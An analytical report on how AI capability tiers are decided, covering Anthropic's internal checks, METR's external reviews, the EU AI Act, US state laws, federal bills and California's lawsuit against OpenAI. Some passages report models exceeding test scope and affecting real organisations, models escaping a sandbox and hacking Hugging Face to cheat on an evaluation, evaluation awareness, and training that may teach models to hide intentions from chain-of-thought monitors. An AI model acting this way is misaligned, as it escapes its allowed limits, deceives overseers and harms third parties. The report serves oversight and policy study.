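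Anthropic narrowed this check slightly in July 2026. Its policy had required it to share unredacted reports with all staff who hold regular clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive them, and the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Two hundred readers are still enough to catch a mistake, provided they include people from outside the teams that wrote the report. The policy doesn't specify how the company chooses them.

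Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names, and can choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all these reports, substantiated or not, and hears promptly about any substantiated one that involves a material safety risk. If a complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. There is no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, the more powerful of the two signatories.

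These channels are best at catching broken rules. If the company followed its procedure, an employee who thinks the chief executive misjudged an ambiguous trial has no violation to report. OpenAI's wording is a little broader, since it lets employees raise concerns about how the company implements its framework as well as about violations. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but this covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

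Anthropic's account of its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy shows the limits of this kind of checking. In October 2024 the company disclosed several shortfalls, including a round of evaluations it had finished three days late. It deserves credit for admitting something so small. But it also judged for itself that every shortfall posed minimal risk, and it responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. It gave a sensible reason, that the shorter interval had led to rushed work, but it didn't need anyone else's agreement to make the change.

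AI companies could easily improve this process by publishing every case in which leadership goes against the advice it receives. OpenAI already documents its advisory group's recommendations and Anthropic collects its staff's objections, so neither would have to create new records. A chief executive could still overrule the experts, and might sometimes be right to, but would have to do so publicly.

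## Outside reviewers who can criticise a decision but not change it

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pointed out a mistake in how Anthropic had counted responses to a staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it asked thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR could publish the mistake, but only Anthropic could correct its report or reconsider the determination that relied on the survey.

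An external review is an outside body's published assessment of a developer's evidence and reasoning. The term is often also used for independent testing and procedural checks. Independent testers run their own evaluations of a model, which adds evidence but doesn't show whether the developer has interpreted its own evidence well. A procedural check establishes whether the developer followed its own policy, for example by testing on schedule and getting the right signatures. The result of that check doesn't depend on whether the developer's argument is sound.

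### Government testers

Governments have done most of this testing. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their results could inform Anthropic's decision, but neither institute had the power to stop the release.

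Outside reviewers may also test a capability for which the developer's policy sets no threshold. In 2026 AISI tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so no score could have moved the model into a higher tier.

AISI's accidental finding mattered more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This is relevant to whether the model might cause harm on its own initiative, which Anthropic does assess. But Anthropic had classified the model in June, and AISI published its report on August 4. The testers' own precautions had also failed, because AISI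 had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR also runs tests, and it has done more than anyone else to check a developer's reasoning in public. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments.

| Published | Anthropic's claim | Nonpublic material METR saw | METR's verdict |
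|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agreed |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five withheld passages, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Very low risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
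| October 2026 | Low risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Internal version of the August report | Agreed, as a best guess |
| November 2026 | Low risk from automated research | Private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a threshold |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first such report, which Anthropic wrote as practice for duties it might adopt later. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe.

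METR's most useful contribution to that pilot was a follow-up question. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. Some concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

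This is good evidence that outsiders can catch a well-meaning company's mistakes about its own model, but weaker evidence that they could catch a dishonest company. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had managed only one interview when it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into its models. METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

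For Opus 4.6, METR's main worry was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR still agreed with the overall rating, but it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence Anthropic didn't have when it decided to release the model.

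### A survey of 16 people

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey that Anthropic relied on heavily to determine that Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research. The main question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so people who put the chance at 40 percent or at one in a thousand would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any number.

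The survey's wording may also have swayed staff's answers. The introduction described the survey to staff as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five people initially gave a higher answer than "Unlikely". Anthropic asked them to clarify what they meant, but did not ask those who had given the reassuring answer. Four of the five ended up at "Unlikely", and the fifth never answered directly. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, rechecking only the worrying answers can only make the result more reassuring.

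METR had a more basic objection to the argument. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results, AI progress could speed up enormously even while people still chose the direction of research. So showing that a model can't fully replace a researcher doesn't show that the risk is low.

Despite its criticisms, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. METR published a second version of the review without two of the criticisms because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the survey, though neither correction changed the determination.

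### From "very low" to "low"

By August 2026 Anthropic had become less confident too. In its Risk Report, it raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", although it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the "low" risk rating as their best guess. They called their METR review "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from the internal version of the report. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the rating will stop being valid as the models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out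 misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had withheld. Only someone with access to both the full report and the published one could have known that the full report was less reassuring.

The November review came closest to disputing a determination. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that their catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

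In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling is one way to meet its threshold for automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it thought it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

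METR also made its own estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinsa reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic's models were probably improving at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, and other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about as well, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so a more independent judge with the same data would have had just as much trouble deciding which side of it Anthropic was on.

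### A review that starts only if the company says yes

Anthropic invited METR to do this work. Anthropic's policy requires external review only if the company has both concluded that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and significantly redacted the public Risk Report.

The second condition makes sense, because outsiders can scrutinise a complete report without special access. The first is circular, because the conclusion that most needs checking also determines whether anybody has to check it. The policy requires a reviewer if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, but not if it makes the more dangerous mistake of wrongly concluding that the model hasn't.

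When Anthropic published its August report, it had not concluded that its models were over the threshold, so it could have released the report without outside review. Readers would then have seen "not yet by a factor of 2" but not how close the private estimate was. Five days after METR published its doubts, Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold. The first condition now presumably holds, although the company based that determination partly on models it has yet to build.

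The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are a decent reply to the charge of circularity. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an external review, so a mistaken or convenient conclusion by the two executives who sign the report no longer prevents one. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for management to pick a friendly one.

Unless the Trust asks for a review of every report, the trustees still have to suspect that something is wrong. Their best clue will probably be the staff criticisms that reach them with each report. If they waited for an obvious problem, they would mostly miss cases like the 1.97, where the dispute is over a few hundredths and a choice of statistical method.

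### More access, more redactions

The terms of METR's work have improved quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed the May and October reviews, though it didn't veto either or redact anything. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove confidential information, but Brinsa reports that METR had sole control over the methods and conclusions. METR could also disclose that redactions had been made and whether they affected its findings.

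According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving "employee-like access" in October. Its six members got company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

But readers could check less of METR's work as it learned more. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its November assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying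 the material was commercially sensitive. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The commercial reason may be sound, but it means outsiders now have to ask whether they can trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

### Whether METR is independent enough

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) that METR, an outside reviewer, is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

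METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It doesn't take cash from the companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who explained if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment, used to head that funder. He now works at Anthropic and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025.

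Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for any evaluator of unreleased models to achieve, because they can test the models only as long as the developer permits it.

The reviews METR published after Gyges wrote in September are the best evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. In them, METR said publicly that Anthropic's monitoring looked worse from the inside and that a threshold Anthropic had called unmet might already have been met. A reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would have left both out. However, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all five reviews. Anthropic may have been right each time, but nobody without the redacted evidence can tell whether a less friendly reviewer would have agreed as often.

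The objection about size is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR also declined to look closely at whether AI research is a good early indicator for automation in other fields, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It did not review the chemical and biological sections of the February report. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which may fill some of these gaps.

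### Proposals for auditing

Anthropic and its competitors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They now have to decide what the auditors should audit.

Third-party compliance reviews are the easiest to set up because the reviewer only checks whether the company followed its own published policy. Anthropic already commissions a narrow version about once a year. The reviewer doesn't need expertise in virology, and a company can't easily excuse a missed deadline. But a compliance review would probably have passed the 16-person survey, since METR mainly criticised the questions and the reasoning, not a broken rule. Compliance reviews may also encourage companies to write vaguer promises. A reviewer can check very little when a policy relies on "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does.

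A more ambitious proposal is to write auditing standards for frontier AI, so that different auditors test the same claims in the same way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Auditors also need an agreed boundary between "low" and "medium" risk before they can certify that a risk is low.

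Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy the methods that work, and scientists who gain nothing from faster development could judge the evidence. Publication would also expose weak or overly friendly evaluators, so it is the most direct answer to Gyges. METR's November assessment, published six weeks later, shows how difficult publication is when the developer controls the redactions.

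Cotra's objection seems right for overall risk ratings but too strong for the smaller claims that support them. METR could see without an industry standard that a missing answer is not a "no", and that an option covering everything below 50 percent can't establish a very low risk. Auditors could start by checking these smaller claims, such as survey counts, dates, test conditions and whether the public summary of a redacted passage is fair. They would leave the overall rating to people willing to defend it as a judgement.

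Every version of outside review is slow. METR began its review of the automated research section on March 6, sent Anthropic its final drafts on April 27 and published in May. The review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model Anthropic had announced in April. The November review appeared nearly four months after Anthropic fixed the list of models to be reviewed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally over a single month. METR (2026) has since described repeating such company-wide assessments periodically as much more promising than reviewing models one at a time as companies release them. Company-wide assessments also cover models that the public never sees. But they can come too late to inform a capability tier decision, because a company has to classify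 each new model when it is ready, and the next assessment may be months away.

None of these proposals would by itself give a reviewer any power over the determination. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a legal agreement giving an auditor enforceable oversight powers. Such a contract might require the company to treat a model as having reached a tier as long as the auditor thinks this plausible. The auditor's objection would then have consequences for the company, at least until the two parties rewrote the contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did before their expert panel had ruled on anything.

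## Governments and courts that can classify a system themselves

Unlike METR, a government can overrule a company's classification if the law allows it. The European Union's AI Act defines a tier and lets a public body place a model in it. California's and New York's frontier AI laws mostly require a company to write, publish and follow its own scale, so the state enforces whatever tier the company chose.

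### How the EU places a model in its top tier

The AI Act's top tier for models is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine noncompliant providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

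*EU AI Act* reproduces Article 51, which places a model in the tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve. Because this definition would be hard to apply directly, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations performed by a computer).

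A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the European line.

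A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act can require such early notice because companies allocate computing power before a large training run begins, according to recital 112, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya. No company could give similar notice that a model was going to be Critical in cybersecurity. If a provider doesn't report a model, the Commission may itself designate the model after becoming aware of it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

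A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show with substantiated arguments that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the tier. This is a rule-out standard like the one Anthropic adopted for itself in 2025, except that the Commission decides whether the company has ruled out the risk. A provider would probably have the best case if its model used a lot of computation but performed poorly. For example, a model trained today with as much computation as Llama 3.1 might be well behind the most advanced models, and benchmark results could show it.

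The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the 10²⁵ threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. The panel has to give reasons for the alert, but the Commission decides. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model, so, unlike under the company safety levels, popularity can count towards a higher tier.

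A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that are new since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait another six months, and by then it may well have replaced the model. Still, the EU has a procedure for leaving the tier, whereas Anthropic did not set one out when it put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

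The provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, as it can with other Commission decisions that affect it directly. EU judges usually check a complex technical assessment for manifest errors rather than redo it, so a provider would have a better chance of proving that the Commission ignored evidence than of persuading the court that its model is harmless.

As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have publicly contested its classification. Providers submit their arguments to the Commission privately, so some may have objected without it being known. The largest developers have little reason to object, because their models are plainly among the most advanced and they already publish safety frameworks.

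### The finer tiers stay with the provider

Systemic risk is a single tier, and it doesn't distinguish a model that helps novices with known weapons from one that can replace a world-leading expert. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show compliance. It leaves signatories to define finer risk tiers in terms of capabilities and to decide which risks are acceptable. OpenAI therefore decides whether its models are High or Critical in Europe too.

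But in Europe, the Commission can check the answer. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so, and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Formally, these powers are much stronger than METR's, though the Commission still needs staff who can test an advanced model well.

### Uses that a provider calls low-risk

The AI Act has another tier, "high-risk", for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Here the provider makes the first determination. Under Article 6, a system for one of the listed uses can escape the tier if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

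- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement
- it only prepares for an assessment

Suppose a company sells software for handling job applications. If the software only converts CVs into a standard format, the company can reasonably claim the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. If it also ranks the applicants, the exemption becomes much harder to defend, and if it profiles them, the Act rules the exemption out. If the company claims the exemption, it must document its reasoning before it sells the software, register the system in an EU database and show that reasoning to a national authority on request.

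As with driving levels, the provider can influence the classification by how it describes the product's purpose. Under Article 80, a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the classification must evaluate the system itself. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply by a deadline. A provider that misses the deadline faces fines.

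Article 80 also provides for a fine for the misclassification itself if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting it in time. Proving the motive would be difficult, however, unless the authority obtained evidence such as internal messages comparing the cost of the two classifications.

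Authorities will have little to enforce for another year. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The delay doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

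The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would also have ended registration for systems that providers themselves exempt, but the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep registration. Without it, authorities would have found it harder to identify doubtful exemptions. A Council document about the proposal also mentions forthcoming guidelines on high-risk classification, which authorities must apply when they evaluate a system under Article 80.

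### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). That threshold is ten times the European one, and Llama 3.1 would fall below it. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses similar thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

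| | EU AI Act, systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue trigger | None | $500 million, for the heaviest duties | $500 million, for the heaviest duties |
| Can the state add a model below the compute trigger? | Yes | No | No |
| Who defines the capability thresholds? | The provider, under Commission supervision | The company | The company |
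| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 requires a large developer in California to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it follows the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

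Both states had considered stricter rules. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law omits that test, which a court could have applied without accepting the company's own classification. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation.

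### Why these laws leave the tier with the company

SB 53 classifies models only by a compute threshold, and a company's most advanced models may all exceed it. The law doesn't specify which of them are dangerous enough to need stronger protection. That depends on thresholds the company wrote and its own interpretation of the evidence.

If OpenAI determines that a model is High in cybersecurity but releases it without the safeguards its framework requires, the Attorney General can compare the determination with the safeguards and sue. If OpenAI instead determines that the model is not High, the Attorney General would have to show that the company broke its own procedure, or that it made a misleading statement that wasn't reasonable or in good faith. An expert's disagreement with the determination wouldn't be enough.

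A company that places its model in a higher tier takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. Fortune (2026) reported that the first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that OpenAI had chosen to treat as High. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the lower tier is legally safer.

Legislators can reasonably argue that any capability threshold they wrote in 2025 might be out of date by now, and that a promise a court can enforce is better than one the company can ignore. The rule against misleading statements also gives employees and outsiders something specific to report. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $1 million for a single violation in California, while the European ceiling would be $600 million.

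### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a secure testing environment and broken into the platform to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

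The complaint's caption cites two laws, neither specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, roughly a serious and unreasonable interference with the rights of the community. SB 53 doesn't appear in the caption or introduction, but it could still become relevant because California courts let plaintiffs use violations of other laws to show that a practice was "unlawful".

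Bonta's argument relies on OpenAI having recognised the danger. The complaint alleges that the company tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The introduction doesn't accuse OpenAI of putting a model in too low a tier or mention the High or Critical tiers. If OpenAI classified the models it tested as highly capable, that would help the state prove what the company knew.

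A court could decide whether OpenAI's statements were misleading and whether its testing was a public nuisance. It could then impose civil penalties and order the company to change how it tests models. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state also wants monetary damages, though the title of the complaint refers only to penalties and court orders. None of this requires the judge to name a tier. An order to monitor every test of an AI agent, for example, would apply whether the model was High, Critical or neither.

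The judge might still have to consider the tier indirectly. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke include its Preparedness Framework, the safeguards it was required to have in July would depend on the tier its models belonged in then. OpenAI could answer that it had not determined they were Critical, and the state could reply that it should have. The court would then review the company's self-assessment, but only to decide liability for past conduct. By the time it ruled, OpenAI would probably have released several newer models.

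A court can force a company to produce evidence, which an invited reviewer can't, but California has struggled to get it from OpenAI. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this alleged obstruction as a central part of the case. If the allegation is accurate, California's subpoenas have so far produced less than METR gets from Anthropic by invitation, though a judge could order OpenAI to hand over more.

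OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a weak defence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

### Federal review before release

The Trump administration in effect already requires approval before some models are released, and one of the bills before Congress would formalise this approach, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Officials had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*.

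In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations complained in a letter to the Senate that the companies' transparency agreements were still voluntary. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. A review based on agreement can work as long as both sides want it to. If a company refused to wait for approval, the government would need another legal power to stop the release.

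As of December 4, the three main proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the company |
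| Who decides whether it is acceptable | Probably the company at first, since there are no binding federal safety standards | The government, which must approve a release | The government, which sets the safety standards |
| Who can block it | The government | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |

MONITOR comes closest to a rule-out standard, because a model without approval stays off the market. Under FRONTIER, the government would presumably have to intervene against a model the company already considered acceptable. None of the three would need a fixed set of capability tiers to work, since the decision whether to block a model is in practice the most important classification.

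FRONTIER has changed since the summer. The original July bill, H.R. 9925, set duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have covered any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock considered that draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. H.R. 9925 would still have overridden new state rules on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Jay Obernolte, the original's Republican sponsor, has not formally joined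 it.

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined on November 19, goes furthest (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for the models that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing. The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

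Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

A government reviewer also has to be competent. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology comments on one proposed framework and says that requirements of this kind bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It adds that with only about five frontier labs, the government could assess their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress pays for enough evaluators. An understaffed agency with the power to approve releases would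 either delay harmless models or approve models it had barely tested.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Lawmakers use compute thresholds mainly because they are easy to check. Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The total is

20,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 5,184,000 seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵

An inspector can estimate training compute from purchase records and electricity bills without knowing anything about biology or hacking. A company can't lower the figure by testing its model carelessly, and it knows the approximate total before training starts. Two inspectors with the same records should get nearly the same answer, whereas METR's estimate of AI acceleration at Anthropic depended heavily on its assumptions.

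The figure is still open to some dispute. Under the EU's rules, it includes computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model before release, so a company near the threshold could argue about which experiments contributed to the finished model. Companies far above the threshold would gain nothing by arguing this.

The more serious problem is that computation is only loosely related to danger. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, then after two years a company can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth as many. The new model would be just as dangerous but well below the line. Techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, can also add a lot of ability for relatively little computation. A large model trained inefficiently, on the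 other hand, may cross the line without being able to do anything dangerous.

Training computation also can't show what people will manage to do with a finished model, because a better scaffold can improve its performance without extra training. It doesn't indicate what kind of danger a model poses either, since training a model that excels at virology could take the same number of operations as training one that excels at poetry.

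Capability thresholds are much closer than compute thresholds to what worries lawmakers, but someone has to interpret the evidence, and that person may work for the developer. The sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models need careful testing and capabilities to decide which safeguards those models need. The EU and California already do roughly this, although California leaves all decisions about capabilities to the developer.

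The compute threshold also needs regular revision. The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament and the Council can block. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change the threshold.

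## How disputes over a classification arise

Disputes over capability tiers last longer than disputes over how much computation went into a model, which two inspectors with the same purchase records can resolve quickly. This is partly because the two sides are often arguing about different things. A critic may be arguing about what a model did while the company is arguing about what a phrase in its policy means, and test results can't settle what the phrase means.

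### Five things people dispute

| What people dispute | Typical question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What can the model do? | More tests, logs, access to the model |
| Meaning | Do those abilities fit the wording of the threshold? | A ruling from whoever has authority to interpret the wording |
| Duty | What must the company do now? | The policy's text, or a court if a law makes the policy binding |
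| Scope | Does the rule cover this model, in this version and this use? | The policy's coverage rules, plus records of what the company ran |
| Standing | Who can demand an answer? | A law, a contract or a court order |

METR's attempt to estimate how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic was an argument about facts, which better data would have narrowed.

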